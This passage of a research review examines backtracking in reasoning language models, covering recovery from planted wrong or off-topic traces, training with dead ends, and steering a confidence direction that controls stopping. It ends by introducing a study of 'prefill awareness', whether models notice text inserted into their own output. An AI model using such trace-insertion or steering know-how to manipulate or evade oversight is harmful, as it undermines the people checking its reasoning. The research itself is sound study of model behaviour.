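Experiments that start a model on a wrong path avoid the problem of timing, because the experimenter knows where the error came from. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) gave partial traces from one model to another, usually stronger, model. They used only traces from which the first model gave a wrong answer when forced to answer. The second model then either answered at once or continued reasoning before it answered. They tested three Qwen3 models and two gpt-oss models on questions from GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options.

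Ballon and colleagues counted how often the second model answered correctly and how often it repeated the first model's wrong answer, which they call anchoring. The ranges cover the different pairs of models.

| | Answers at once, after 20% of the trace | Answers at once, after 80% | Continues, after 20% | Continues, after 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, right answer | 21–34% | 16–25% | 43–68% | 26–50% |
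| GPQA-Diamond, same wrong answer | 28–51% | 50–66% | 15–33% | 30–57% |
| MMLU-Pro, right answer | 14–30% | 9–24% | 46–69% | 21–45% |
| MMLU-Pro, same wrong answer | 28–42% | 57–75% | 14–24% | 40–60% |

Continuing to reason helped every pair on both sets of questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a model that was given most of a wrong trace and answered immediately did no better than random guessing among four options, and it repeated the trace's wrong answer at least twice as often as guessing would. When the same model could continue reasoning, it answered correctly up to half the time. This is the clearest evidence that reasoning after a wrong start can change the outcome.

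Recovery is weaker evidence that the model notices the error, because a fresh attempt at the question would also count as recovering. Models don't ignore the inherited text completely, since they recover less often when they inherit more of it. Some of that fall may come from the choice of questions, though. A weak model that is still wrong after 80% of its trace is probably facing a harder question than one that is wrong after 20%. Wang and Zhu also found that a forced answer often fails only because the calculation is unfinished, so part of the benefit of continuing is the chance to finish it.

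Ballon and colleagues also tracked each model's answers along its own reasoning traces. The full trace raised accuracy by 18 to 33 points over answering with no reasoning, mostly by replacing wrong answers with right ones. But on 7–11% of the GPQA-Diamond questions and 4–5% of the MMLU-Pro questions, the model was right before it reasoned and wrong afterward.

### Recovering from irrelevant reasoning

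Li and Goyal (2026), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, set a task that looks easier. They took questions that a model could already solve, cut its trace partway through, inserted the opening fifth of the same model's trace for a different question, and had the model continue. In one example, a passage on carbon dating interrupts a trace about solving an equation. To recover, the model only has to identify the passage as off-topic and go back to the equation.

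Across 15 open models, the average recovery rate was 74.9% in mathematics and 59.1% in programming, on questions that every model had solved in all eight attempts. Rates varied widely between models. In mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B, one of the smallest, recovered 98.4% of the time. AM-Thinking-32B, which had the highest ordinary mathematics scores of the 15, recovered 33.4% of the time, and LIMO-32B, trained on only 817 carefully chosen examples, recovered 29.3% of the time. In the equation example, the distracted model finishes the carbon-dating problem and answers with an age in years.

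Von Recum and colleagues found that models usually recover from an inserted mistake, and that larger models recover more reliably. Much of their disagreement with Li and Goyal may come from what each group inserted. Von Recum and colleagues inserted something short, such as a faulty step or a paragraph, while Li and Goyal inserted a fifth of a complete trace, which is enough to establish a new problem.

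Distraction did the most harm at the start of the trace, before the model had restated the question. When Li and Goyal kept the first paragraph of the original trace, where the model usually restates the question, average recovery rose above 83.5% for every model except AM-Thinking-32B and LIMO-32B. Although the question was in the prompt throughout, recovery seems to depend heavily on whether the model's own text contains a reminder of it, and much less on a general ability to detect that something has gone wrong.

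In a companion test that showed the opposite failure, Li and Goyal gave models the beginning of a stronger model's correct solution to problems that those models had solved at most once in eight attempts. Even with this help, no model succeeded more than 9.2% of the time on the mathematics problems that the tested models had in common. On each model's own set of hard problems, nearly a fifth of the inserted passages already contained the right answer, but the models often rejected it and moved to a wrong one. A tendency to reconsider can therefore lead a model away from good reasoning as well as bad.

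This agrees with older findings on ordinary language models. *AhaPro* (2026) recounts studies in which self-correction without outside feedback was unreliable and sometimes changed right answers to wrong ones. Models did better when experimenters told them where the error was, which suggests that finding a mistake is a large part of the difficulty.

### Reversal in a model that writes no trace

*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* studies Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that does its extra computation before it writes anything, by passing its activations through the same block of layers repeatedly. A sceptic can dismiss a written "wait" as imitation of the way people write, but that can't explain backtracking during these passes. Huginn's developers trained it with varying numbers of passes, so the output stage can turn the activations after any pass into a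 proper answer. The study ran 30 passes on each of 260 four-option questions, with the options in 25 different orders, and recorded the probability of each option after every pass.

When asked what starfish are classified as, Huginn first spreads its probability across the options, then favours "fish", and then switches to "echinoderm". Such switches, classed as backtracking in the study, occurred in 32% of cases. In 72% of the switches, the model abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, in 22% the next closest, and in 6% the least similar.

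The study reports that cases with a switch were 34% more accurate than cases without one. This must be a relative difference. Since 52% of the switches ended on the right answer, a gap of 34 percentage points would put accuracy in the other cases at about 18%, worse than guessing. A relative gain of 34% puts it at about 39%.

The three kinds of abandoned option add up to 100%, so either no switch abandoned the right answer or the table leaves those cases out. If every switch started from a wrong answer, choosing at random among the other three options would reach the right one 33% of the time. The reported 52% is clearly better, but it also means nearly half the switches went from one wrong answer to another.

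The study also varied the difficulty of the questions. The model's probabilities took 54% more passes to stabilise when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. (According to the abstract, implausible options shorten this phase by 54%, but the same figures give a reduction of about 35%.) When none of the options was right, the probabilities stayed spread out through all 30 passes.

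These results show that a model can switch from a superficially attractive answer to a better one without writing any text for a reader. They don't show that such a switch happens when a model writes "wait". Huginn's "commitment" is an option that leads for a few passes during the computation of a single token, whereas a reasoning model that has written "the answer is 14" must continue from those words. An ordinary reasoning model could make all its reversals silently and express doubt at other points in its text. The study itself suggests that an unfaithful trace may be an incomplete account of a real internal search, in which case the written backtracking would be poor evidence of when that search happened. The study also tested only one small model on 260 purpose-built questions, so it can't show how common such reversals are in larger models.

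### Early repairs and late bursts

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi found late clusters of backtracking in written traces, and their figures show how much timing matters. They had Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, score how strongly each line of its own AIME traces retracted or redid earlier work. They counted backtracks no more than 500 words apart as one burst.

On the 2024 problems, at least 93% of right traces and more than 99% of wrong ones contained moderate backtracking. It began after about 2,000 words in right traces and 3,000 in wrong ones. The traces differed most in their last twentieth, where moderate backtracks made up 4–5% of the lines in right traces and 21–25% in wrong ones. Right traces had just under two bursts of two or more backtracks, while wrong traces had nearly five. Wrong traces also had more bursts in eleven other combinations of model and dataset, although the gap was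 small on GPQA-Diamond.

As with d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's changes of strategy, the link between late bursts of backtracking and wrong answers doesn't show that backtracking causes errors. A model that has found a solution may backtrack less near the end of its trace because it is writing the solution up. The pattern also fits a model that detects that something is wrong but can't fix it, as often happened with Luo and colleagues' agents. On that reading, late bursts are evidence of a working error signal, since the model reconsiders more when it is wrong.

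Early backtracking barely predicts whether a trace will fail. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi built a filter that scored each trace from its backtracking so far and dropped those likely to fail. At 2,000 words, it dropped 22% of the 2024 traces and 27% of the 2025 ones. The traces it kept were right 73.5% and 64.5% of the time, compared with 73.2% and 64.5% for all traces. At 12,000 words, the filter raised accuracy to 79.4% and 69.3%, but dropping every trace longer than 12,000 words did slightly better, though it removed more traces. The scores come from a small model judging its own traces, with no human standard to check them against.

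### Helpful on unfamiliar arithmetic, harmful on capital cities

A model that backtracks usefully should do so on questions that need it. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, found that small models distilled from R1 are often bad at choosing when to backtrack, and that the first word of the trace can determine whether they do. Traces that begin with "Okay" tend to be long and full of checking, while those that begin with "To" tend to go straight to an answer.

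On arithmetic in unusual number bases, the models wrote short, direct traces by default, and making them start with a word like "Okay" improved performance by up to 60%. On questions about capital cities, they wrote long traces by default but did better with short ones.

In one of the arithmetic examples, an 8-billion-parameter model adds 66 and 50 in base 7. By default it works column by column, mishandles the carry and answers 116. When its trace starts with "Okay", it converts the numbers to base 10, also adds the columns directly in base 7, and gets 146, which is right. It writes "wait" several times but never states a wrong total that it has to retract. The improvement came from a slower method and a second calculation, so the example is better evidence of checking than of correction.

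Reconsidering can do damage. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model's trace starts with "The", it immediately gives Athens as the capital of Greece. If the trace starts with "Okay" instead, the model first recalls Athens, then writes "wait", considers Thessaloniki, and goes back and forth until it settles on Thessaloniki. Redoing a calculation in base 7 gives the model new information about whether its answer is right, but re-examining a remembered fact may not, and each further pass is another chance to abandon the right answer.

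Nguyen and colleagues changed only the opening word, but that word affects the trace's length and method as well as its backtracking. Their results therefore show when a reflective style helps, but can't isolate the effect of the retractions.

### What training with and without backtracking shows

Training experiments can make that separation more cleanly, because the experimenter decides whether a model ever sees a mistake and its repair. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) trained very small models from scratch on Sudoku and on CountDown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. Some models learned from the full record of a search program, including its dead ends, and others learned only from the correct path.

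Qin and colleagues then compared the two kinds of model using equal amounts of compute. A model trained with backtracking ran one long search, while a model trained without it made many separate attempts and succeeded if any was right. This comparison is fair only for problems where checking a solution is easy, as it is here. The backtracking models did better on Sudoku but worse on CountDown. Qin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to depth, since a Sudoku solution requires many more successive choices, so starting over wastes more work. On CountDown, the backtracking models also copied the inefficiencies of the search program, and making them larger didn't help.

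Reinforcement learning changed the result on CountDown. The backtracking model then solved nearly 70% of the test puzzles, although the search program it had learned from solved only 57% of its own puzzles. The model had found better ways to search than those in its training data. The model trained without backtracking solved around 42% on its first attempt, a large improvement, but its attempts became so alike that extra attempts added little.

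In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of backtracking in the examples they showed a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model before reinforcement learning. The best number of backtracks per example rose with the difficulty of the puzzle. On Arc 1D, a set of short pattern puzzles, examples with no backtracking worked best and led to 90.8% accuracy. On Countdown, one backtrack worked best, giving 69.7% accuracy compared with 38.9% for none. On Sudoku, five worked best, giving 28.9% compared with 14.4%, and training broke down with one or ten. Three puzzles are too few to establish a general rule, but the gains on the two harder ones are large.

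In a separate test on Countdown, Cai and colleagues used traces from a stronger model as examples and found that those ending in wrong answers prepared the model for reinforcement learning almost as well as those ending in right ones. When they instead paired each puzzle with a trace for a different puzzle, accuracy after reinforcement learning was zero. The model seems to learn the practice of trying something, rejecting it and trying again on the problem at hand, which reinforcement learning can then improve.

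*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (ICML 2026) gives a theoretical argument for the same division of labour. It treats reasoning as finding a path through a graph, and proves that a model trained only to imitate perfect shortest paths doesn't learn to backtrack efficiently, because its training examples contain no dead ends. A model rewarded only for reaching the goal does learn this, and in the paper's setting it needs exponentially less computation to reach the goal.

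In all these puzzles a dead end is easy to recognize, because the solver has used every number without reaching the target, or no digit fits the square. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem usually has no such obvious sign, so these results, like those in *BODHI*, are weak evidence about backtracking after a committed answer.

Li and Goyal compared models trained on data closer to ordinary reasoning traces. They fine-tuned small models on traces from AM-Thinking-32B, the strong model that recovered poorly from distraction, and kept only traces that ended in right answers. The small models inherited this weakness. They recovered less often than models trained on traces from QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B, although both groups did equally well on ordinary problems. Reinforcement learning then raised their recovery rate by 15 to 29 points, compared with 5 to 8 points for their accuracy on ordinary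 problems, and closed the gap in recovery. Li and Goyal suggest that fine-tuning had shown the models only successful reasoning, while reinforcement learning also exposed them to their own failures and rewarded them for recovering.

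## What inside the model decides between stopping and backtracking

The three views of backtracking differ on what makes a model write "wait" after it has stated an answer. The model may have an internal estimate of whether the answer is right and backtrack when that estimate is low, which is roughly what the correction view requires. Or "wait" may be a verbal habit learned in training. Changing the model's internal confidence should change how often it backtracks if an estimate drives backtracking, but should leave the rate about the same if habit does.

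### How often models repeat an answer

Cheng and colleagues tested this most directly, on three open 32-billion-parameter models: Olmo 3 Think, Qwen 3, and a Qwen model distilled from R1. They took up to 200 questions from each of three mathematics benchmarks (AIME 2026, GSM8K and OMEGA-500) and two multiple-choice benchmarks (GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro). Four traces per question gave just over 3,000 finished traces per model. A language model marked the answer proposals in these traces. It found about 79% of the mathematics proposals that the researchers had marked by hand, so the true counts are probably somewhat higher.

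| Model | Traces with only one distinct answer | Average proposals in those traces | Backtracking word after a mid-trace proposal | Backtracking word after the final proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 84.4% | 8.6 | 60.6% | 1.6% |
| Qwen 3 | 89.3% | 6.0 | 52.2% | 0.9% |
| Distilled R1 | 87.6% | 4.7 | 61.8% | 1.9% |

The large gap between the last two columns is partly due to how mid-trace proposals are defined. A model that writes "wait" after a proposal will usually state an answer again later, which makes the earlier proposal a mid-trace one. The gap shows that a backtracking word is a good sign that the model won't stop yet, but it doesn't show why the model writes that word.

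The results for separate benchmarks give some support to both explanations. On GSM8K, where the models were right about 95% of the time, traces with a single answer contained 6.2–8.6 proposals. On GPQA-Diamond, where they were right 60–67% of the time, such traces contained 3.2–6.7, and every model made fewer proposals than on GSM8K. If models repeated an answer only out of doubt, they should make more proposals on GPQA-Diamond, although a school-level arithmetic problem is also much quicker to re-check than a chemistry problem. Backtracking words were more common on the harder benchmark, following 64–79% of mid-trace proposals on GPQA-Diamond and 38–41% on GSM8K.

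Models also use the word "wait" for more than one purpose. *Oops, Wait* (2026) separates uses before the jump in the answer's probability, when the model is typically still exploring alternatives, from uses after it, when the model is typically re-checking. Cheng and colleagues' mid-trace proposals include both, so we can't tell from their counts how much of the backtracking comes from real doubt.

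### The earlier search for a backtracking direction

Venhoff and colleagues obtained the backtracking direction for their 2025 steering experiments by averaging activations over passages labelled as backtracking and subtracting the average over all the text. The passages included up to ten tokens of the backtracking itself, so the direction could represent either the act of writing "wait" or the reason for it. They used the same method to compute a direction for expressing uncertainty, and found that most of the behaviours they studied had distinct directions.

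Ward and colleagues found that their direction worked best when they computed it from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually around the start of the previous sentence. Something that encourages backtracking is therefore present before the model writes "wait".

Ward and colleagues computed the direction twice from the same traces, once using the base model Llama-3.1-8B and once using the version distilled from R1. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Both made the reasoning model backtrack, but neither made the base model backtrack. When the researchers fed the base model's direction directly into the output stage, it did not favour "wait" or "but". They concluded that the base model already represents a more abstract concept, and that reasoning training connects this concept to backtracking.

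In a post on the Alignment Forum, Ward, Lin and colleagues report inconclusive attempts to confirm that this concept is uncertainty, the obvious candidate. The direction was active through much of ordinary text and predicted backtracking poorly, so they suspect it is one of several signals. Adding random noise to the activations also made the model write "wait" more often, though the effect was far smaller than with their direction.

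### A direction built from stated confidence

Cheng and colleagues built a direction for confidence without using any examples of backtracking, then tested whether it affected backtracking.

After each proposal, they inserted the start of a sentence in which the model rates its confidence in the answer from 0 to 9. They read off the probability $p(d)$ of each digit $d$ and calculated the expected rating,

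$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \, p(d).$$

If the model gives a probability of 0.5 to 8 and 0.5 to 6, its stated confidence is 7. They then divided the proposals at the median, took 100 with high confidence ($M^+$) and 100 with low confidence ($M^-$), and subtracted the average activations:

$$v_{\text{conf}} = \frac{1}{|M^+|}\sum_{p \in M^+} h(p) - \frac{1}{|M^-|}\sum_{q \in M^-} h(q).$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at the last token of the inserted text, just before the rating. For comparison, they built a commitment direction, $v_{\text{commit}}$, from the difference between final and mid-trace proposals, so it comes directly from the behaviour it is meant to control.

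Stated confidence predicts stopping poorly, so it was uncertain whether the confidence direction would affect backtracking. The rank correlation between stated confidence and stopping was 0.15 over all proposals, out of a possible maximum of about 0.59. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, it was 0.01.

They then steered at the last token of each proposal and measured the change in the probability that the next token would be a backtracking word. At full strength, the vector they added was as long as the average activation at that point in the model. In a separate test, they steered at the confidence rating. The table gives the results on 500 held-out proposals, about half of which were final.

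| Model | Direction | Backtracking probability: subtracted | Backtracking probability: added | Stated confidence: subtracted | Stated confidence: added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Confidence | +0.361 | −0.224 | −3.50 | +1.22 |
| Olmo 3 | Commitment | +0.258 | −0.298 | −0.47 | +0.61 |
| Qwen 3 | Confidence | +0.423 | −0.222 | −3.28 | +1.00 |
| Qwen 3 | Commitment | +0.399 | −0.242 | −0.63 | +0.60 |
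| Distilled R1 | Confidence | +0.403 | −0.341 | −5.20 | +0.89 |
| Distilled R1 | Commitment | +0.432 | −0.382 | −0.29 | +0.27 |

The confidence direction changed backtracking about as much as the direction built for that purpose. Adding the confidence direction had a smaller effect than subtracting it, mainly because backtracking is already rare after final proposals. In Olmo 3, adding it lowered the probability of backtracking by 0.365 at mid-trace proposals but only 0.074 at final ones. Subtracting it at final proposals, where the model had been about to stop, raised the probability by 0.425.

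These figures slightly overstate how well the directions perform, because Cheng and colleagues built a separate version of each direction from each benchmark and reported the one that did best on the test proposals. The best version for backtracking was often not the best for stated confidence. But the confidence directions from different benchmarks were very similar (cosine similarity of at least 0.85), so the choice of version probably matters little.

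### Why the effect runs only one way

The confidence direction changes both backtracking and stated confidence, while the commitment direction changes backtracking but has much less effect on stated confidence. A simple explanation is that the model first assesses its answer, and this assessment then influences both its confidence rating and its choice between stopping and going on. On this account, the confidence direction changes the assessment, while the commitment direction changes only the later choice.

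The words that each direction favours fit this explanation. In Olmo 3, adding the confidence direction favours words like "flawless", and subtracting it favours words like "questionable". Adding the commitment direction favours the start of the end-of-thinking marker, and subtracting it favours "However", "But" and "Therefore". The confidence direction also affects backtracking most when added in the middle layers, whereas the commitment direction stays effective through the last layers.

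The two directions are nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity that averaged 0.028 and never exceeded 0.122, so moving the activations along one hardly moves them along the other. The confidence direction therefore can't work only because it is a copy of the commitment direction. Both can still affect backtracking because later layers combine many signals before the model chooses a word.

The commitment direction seems to raise stated confidence by about 30–60% as much as the confidence direction does. Much of this similarity comes from the rating scale, which stops at 9. Many proposals already had high ratings, so neither direction could raise them much. Among proposals with low initial ratings, the confidence direction raised the rating far more than the commitment direction did.

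Confidence tends to rise over the course of a trace, so the confidence direction might only represent how late a proposal comes. To test this, Cheng and colleagues rebuilt the direction from high- and low-confidence proposals at similar positions. This removed 83% of the difference in position, but the rebuilt direction kept 89% of the effect on backtracking. A second direction, built from the probability of a backtracking word, changed backtracking even more than the confidence direction did but hardly changed stated confidence, so the model's likelihood of writing "wait" is evidently not a measure of its confidence.

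### Confident wording compared with internal confidence

A model's own wording could also influence whether it stops. Writing "I am confident that the answer is 14" might lead it to stop regardless of its internal estimate. Cheng and colleagues tested this on answers that the model had proposed mid-trace and then followed with a backtracking word. They either replaced the proposal with a confidently worded one, added a sentence after it, or left the text unchanged and steered the model at the proposal's last token. The added sentence was either confident or neutral ("So the answer is", followed by the answer). In each cell below, the first figure is the change in how often the model ended its reasoning within 128 tokens, and the second is the change in the probability that a backtracking word came next, both in percentage points.

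| Intervention | Olmo 3 | Qwen 3 | Distilled R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with a confident sentence | +3.0 / +1.0 | +6.6 / +0.9 | +15.2 / −6.2 |
| Add a neutral sentence | +6.2 / +6.3 | +18.2 / −3.4 | +23.8 / −10.8 |
| Add a confident sentence | +15.9 / −2.7 | +27.3 / −13.9 | +44.2 / −31.0 |
| Add the confidence direction | +10.5 / −47.9 | +15.6 / −70.3 | +26.2 / −70.8 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that internal confidence controls backtracking more reliably than wording does. That is clearly true for the choice of the next word, but adding a confident sentence made every model stop more often than steering did. Much of that effect came from repeating the answer, since the neutral sentence alone produced 39% to 67% of it. Models often state an answer several times just before they stop, so an extra statement may make the text resemble the end of a trace. This is evidence that habits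 of wording influence stopping.

In Qwen 3, steering lowered the probability of a backtracking word by 70 percentage points but raised the probability of stopping soon afterward by only 16. Most of the time, the model kept reasoning without the word "wait". This may be because steering at a single token is too brief to change what follows, but a fall in backtracking words can still greatly overstate the change in the model's behaviour.

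Steering did better than editing the text at making a model continue when it was about to stop. In Qwen 3, subtracting the confidence direction reduced the share of traces that ended within 256 tokens by 27.8 points, compared with 15.8 points for replacing the final proposal with a hedged one and 4.6 points for adding a hedged sentence.

### Effects on the rest of the trace

To see whether the effect lasts, Cheng and colleagues also steered at every token after a proposal, using lower strengths. After mid-trace proposals, raising confidence shortened the rest of the trace by 1,323 tokens and reduced the number of further proposals by 4.18, averaged over the three models. Lowering it added 2,511 tokens and 4.75 proposals. Accuracy never changed by more than 1.2 points at these strengths, but stronger steering, which subtracted the confidence direction at half strength, lowered Qwen 3's accuracy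 by 41 points.

For example, one AIME problem about sets of integers has the answer 107. Without steering, Olmo 3 proposes 107 and then writes that the answer might be smaller, since this is an olympiad problem. When steered toward higher confidence, it writes that it has reached 107 consistently and stops.

If a model can skip four statements of its answer without losing accuracy, most of those statements were probably redundant, as the decoration view predicts. But the average mostly reflects traces that contained only one answer. Cheng and colleagues therefore looked separately at two groups of proposals. The first group was wrong proposals on questions where the model had reached the right answer in the same trace or another one. The second was right proposals on questions where the model had ended with a wrong answer at least once. The totals below combine all three models.

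| | Wrong proposals corrected | Right proposals changed to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence lowered | 136 of 744 (18.3%) | 73 of 652 (11.2%) |
| No steering | 121 of 744 (16.3%) | 58 of 652 (8.9%) |
| Confidence raised | 97 of 744 (13.0%) | 45 of 652 (6.9%) |

Lowering the model's confidence led to 15 more corrections and 15 more errors. It seems to make the model more likely to change its answer, whether right or wrong, without making it better at detecting mistakes. The differences are small and chance could explain some of them, but they are what one would expect if the experimenters had changed the model's estimate without giving it new information about the problem.

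Cheng and colleagues also raised the model's confidence slightly from the start of the trace, before it had proposed anything. This shortened traces by 8–20% and lowered average accuracy by 0.4–2.3 points. When they waited 5,000 tokens before steering, traces were only 3–10% shorter, but accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +0.4 points. They suggest that raising confidence too early makes the model overconfident at steps where backtracking would have helped. That is plausible, but the confidence interval for their largest example, a five-point drop for Olmo 3 on AIME, includes zero.

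### A similar signal from a guessing game

*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) uses a game to find a direction in Qwen3-8B's activations, rather than asking the model how confident it is, which might bring in ideas about confidence that have little to do with its reasoning. In 300 scripted conversations, a player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and gets +1 or −1 after each attempt. The researchers took paragraphs written after the player had worked out the rule, and subtracted the model's average activations before the text that satisfies the rule from those after it. The resulting direction should represent something like "this is going well".

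Activations along the direction also fell sharply just before Qwen3-8B backtracked on AIME mathematics questions. Steering upward made the model backtrack in fewer traces and made it more likely to say that a partial solution would succeed, while steering downward did the opposite. Since the game involved neither backtracking nor confidence ratings, this is good independent support for Cheng and colleagues' explanation, though only in one small model. *Backtracking is Decorative* likewise describes an internal evaluator that provides input to the gate for backtracking.

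The same experiments show that the signal isn't purely an estimate of success. Jiang and colleagues trained copies of the model to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit", and activations along the direction then rose when the copies used that word. When told to use the word in variable names, which has no bearing on whether a program works, the copies also wrote shorter code with fewer comments, as the original model did when steered upward. The direction may also represent a generally terse, assertive style, which would reduce both comments and backtracking.

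Internal confidence also affects whether a model answers at all. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers let models decline to answer. The models declined less often when the researchers boosted the confidence signal and more often when they suppressed it. A link between confidence and backtracking would therefore be one case of a more general pattern.

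### Why the natural mechanism may be different

Confidence can't be the only thing that makes a model stop. Cheng and colleagues noticed that in some traces the model stops even though its stated confidence is low, writing that it has spent a long time on the problem and will go with its current answer. They suggest that high confidence may be sufficient, but not necessary, for a model to commit to an answer.

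Steering also shows only that a direction *can* change behaviour. Without steering, the model may rarely use that direction, or may use it much less strongly than the experimenters did. To check this, Cheng and colleagues measured how far the unsteered activations at each proposal pointed along the confidence direction. This measure's correlation with stopping was 0.49 in Olmo 3 and 0.64 in Qwen 3, out of a possible 0.87. It remained positive in traces that ended in a wrong answer (0.36 and 0.58), where stated confidence was nearly useless. These two models therefore seem to carry a signal related to stopping that their confidence ratings don't fully reflect.

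In the distilled R1 model, steering along the direction controlled stopping well, but without steering, the direction's correlation with stopping was zero. It still predicted the probability of a backtracking word, as it did in Olmo 3 and Qwen 3. The distilled model learned from R1's traces, while the other two also went through reinforcement learning. Cheng and colleagues propose testing whether reinforcement learning strengthens the link between confidence and stopping.

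### When reasoning conflicts with a first guess

Dang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The First Impression Problem*, identify one cause of the low confidence that may lead to backtracking. They argue that a model forms a rough guess as soon as it reads a question, and that it keeps reflecting when its reasoning leads to a different answer.

They measured the guess by making the model answer without reasoning, 64 times per question with varied prompts. For multiple-choice questions, the conflict was the share of these direct answers that differed from the model's final answer after reasoning. For numerical questions, it was the average distance between the direct answers and the final one. For example, when R1 counts the letter r in "strawberry", its first guess is 2 and its reasoning gives 3. After reaching this correct count, it writes "wait" and begins to express doubt about it.

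Dang and colleagues tested R1, QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 on letter counting, logic questions and AIME problems. They divided each set of questions in half by the amount of conflict, and traces in the high-conflict half were 21–43% longer. In the cases they examined, the models took about as long to reach a first answer whatever the level of conflict, and most of the extra text came afterward. This makes it less likely that the traces were longer only because the questions were harder.

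This check is weaker for AIME. The 2024 set has only 30 problems, and the models' direct answers were almost never right. In one example, R1 guesses about 20 and the answer is 211. If most of the guesses are small numbers like this, "conflict" partly measures how large the correct answer is.

Their best evidence comes from changing the guess. They fine-tuned the distilled model on 50 rephrased statements of an answer to a letter-counting question, then asked it that question. Where the original guess had been close, the model's response was 454.9 tokens long after training on a wrong answer, compared with 355.5 after training on unrelated wrong statements. Where the original guess had been far off, the response was 412.1 tokens long after training on the right answer, compared with 600.8 after training on unrelated right statements. Training on wrong answers also lowered accuracy by 6 points,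 so the model sometimes adopted the false guess rather than only using more tokens.

In another experiment, Dang and colleagues deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model reached its first answer. The text after that answer became 31–53% shorter, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved. They believe that re-reading the question brings back the first guess, and they found that the model's attention to the question was over four times as high at moments of reflection as elsewhere. But deleting the question also removes what the model would need for a real check. So the results show that models return to the question when they reflect, but not that re-reading it brings back the first guess.

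The models also reflected out of habit, doing some re-checking even when the guess and the reasoning agreed. Fine-tuning the distilled model on short solutions cut the length of its letter-counting traces by about half, which suggests that much of that length was habit. After the fine-tuning, high-conflict traces were still 27% longer than low-conflict ones, compared with 32% before.

This complicates the view that backtracking is real correction. Conflict with a first guess is a useful warning when the guess is good, but on these tasks the guesses were usually much worse than the reasoning. A real internal signal can therefore lead a model to backtrack from a right answer because it conflicts with a wrong first guess.

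### Why a model defends one forced answer and drops another

These findings suggest an explanation for how a model treats an answer that an experimenter writes into its trace, though the explanation combines separate experiments and none tested all of it. The model keeps the answer when it fits the model's first guess and nothing in the trace counts against it, because the model's confidence is then high. The model drops the answer when its confidence is low and it has an alternative, either from its first guess or from its reasoning.

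Experiments on ordinary question answering support parts of this. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Gemma 3 12B answered two-choice questions about the latitude of cities, then answered them again. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when that answer was visible. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer added no new information.

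In the same study, whether the model switched answers depended on both its confidence and the reliability of contrary advice. With its first answer hidden, the model received advice to choose the other option from a source described as right 50% of the time. Such advice is worthless on a two-option question, but the model still switched more than half the time when its initial confidence was below 0.77, and rarely when it was well above that. When the source was described as right 70% of the time, the threshold rose to 0.96. If a contradictory step in a reasoning trace acts like contrary advice, a small change in confidence could decide whether the model keeps or abandons its answer. That comparison is a guess, since these questions involved no reasoning traces.

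The festival question shows what the combined explanation predicts. The right answer is 15. Suppose the model first guesses 14 by subtracting one date from the other.

| Forced answer | First guess (14) | Reasoning so far | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Agrees | Nothing against it | The model defends 14 |
| 14 | Agrees | Notes that both end days count | Long backtracking, with either answer possible |
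| 15 | Conflicts | Supports it | The model doubts 15, then usually keeps it |
| 40 | Conflicts | Conflicts | The model drops 40 quickly |

Two earlier results fit these predictions. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, models usually kept a wrong but tempting first impression through long reasoning. Models usually dropped a planted wrong answer to a trivial question about even numbers, presumably because the right answer was easy to see.

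Other results fit less well. Nguyen and colleagues' small model abandoned Athens as the capital of Greece while reflecting, although nothing in its first guess or its evidence favoured another city. A habit of reflecting can therefore sometimes make a model abandon an answer without any real conflict. Conversely, on a very hard question, a model may keep a forced answer it has little confidence in because it has nothing better to replace it with. That could explain some of the wrong answers that never changed in Datta and colleagues' tests on Humanity's Last Exam.

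A direct test would use two wrong answers to the same question: the model's most common first guess and an answer it almost never guesses. The experimenter would insert each at the same point in a copy of the same trace, measure the model's confidence, and let the model continue. If the explanation is right, the model should backtrack less often from its common guess than from the rare one. Lowering its confidence by steering should then make it drop the common guess more often.

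## Whether the model treats a forced answer as its own

When a model abandons an answer that an experimenter wrote into its trace, it may have found an error, gone back to the answer it would have given anyway, or reacted to a sentence that doesn't read like its own writing. Only the first is correction of reasoning, but all three can produce the same "wait". For example, if an experimenter adds "The duration is therefore 14 days" to an informal trace in the festival question, the model might write "wait" and end on 15 for any of these reasons.

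### Reversals where there is no error to find

To separate them, it helps to use questions that have no wrong answer. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues used such questions in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a study carried out partly at the UK AI Security Institute. They define prefill awareness as a model's ability to distinguish its own earlier output from text that someone else has inserted or edited.

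They wrote 1,527 questions of taste, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and asked each one in seven phrasings. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way every time. Eight models had enough stable preferences (346 to 673 each): Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3.

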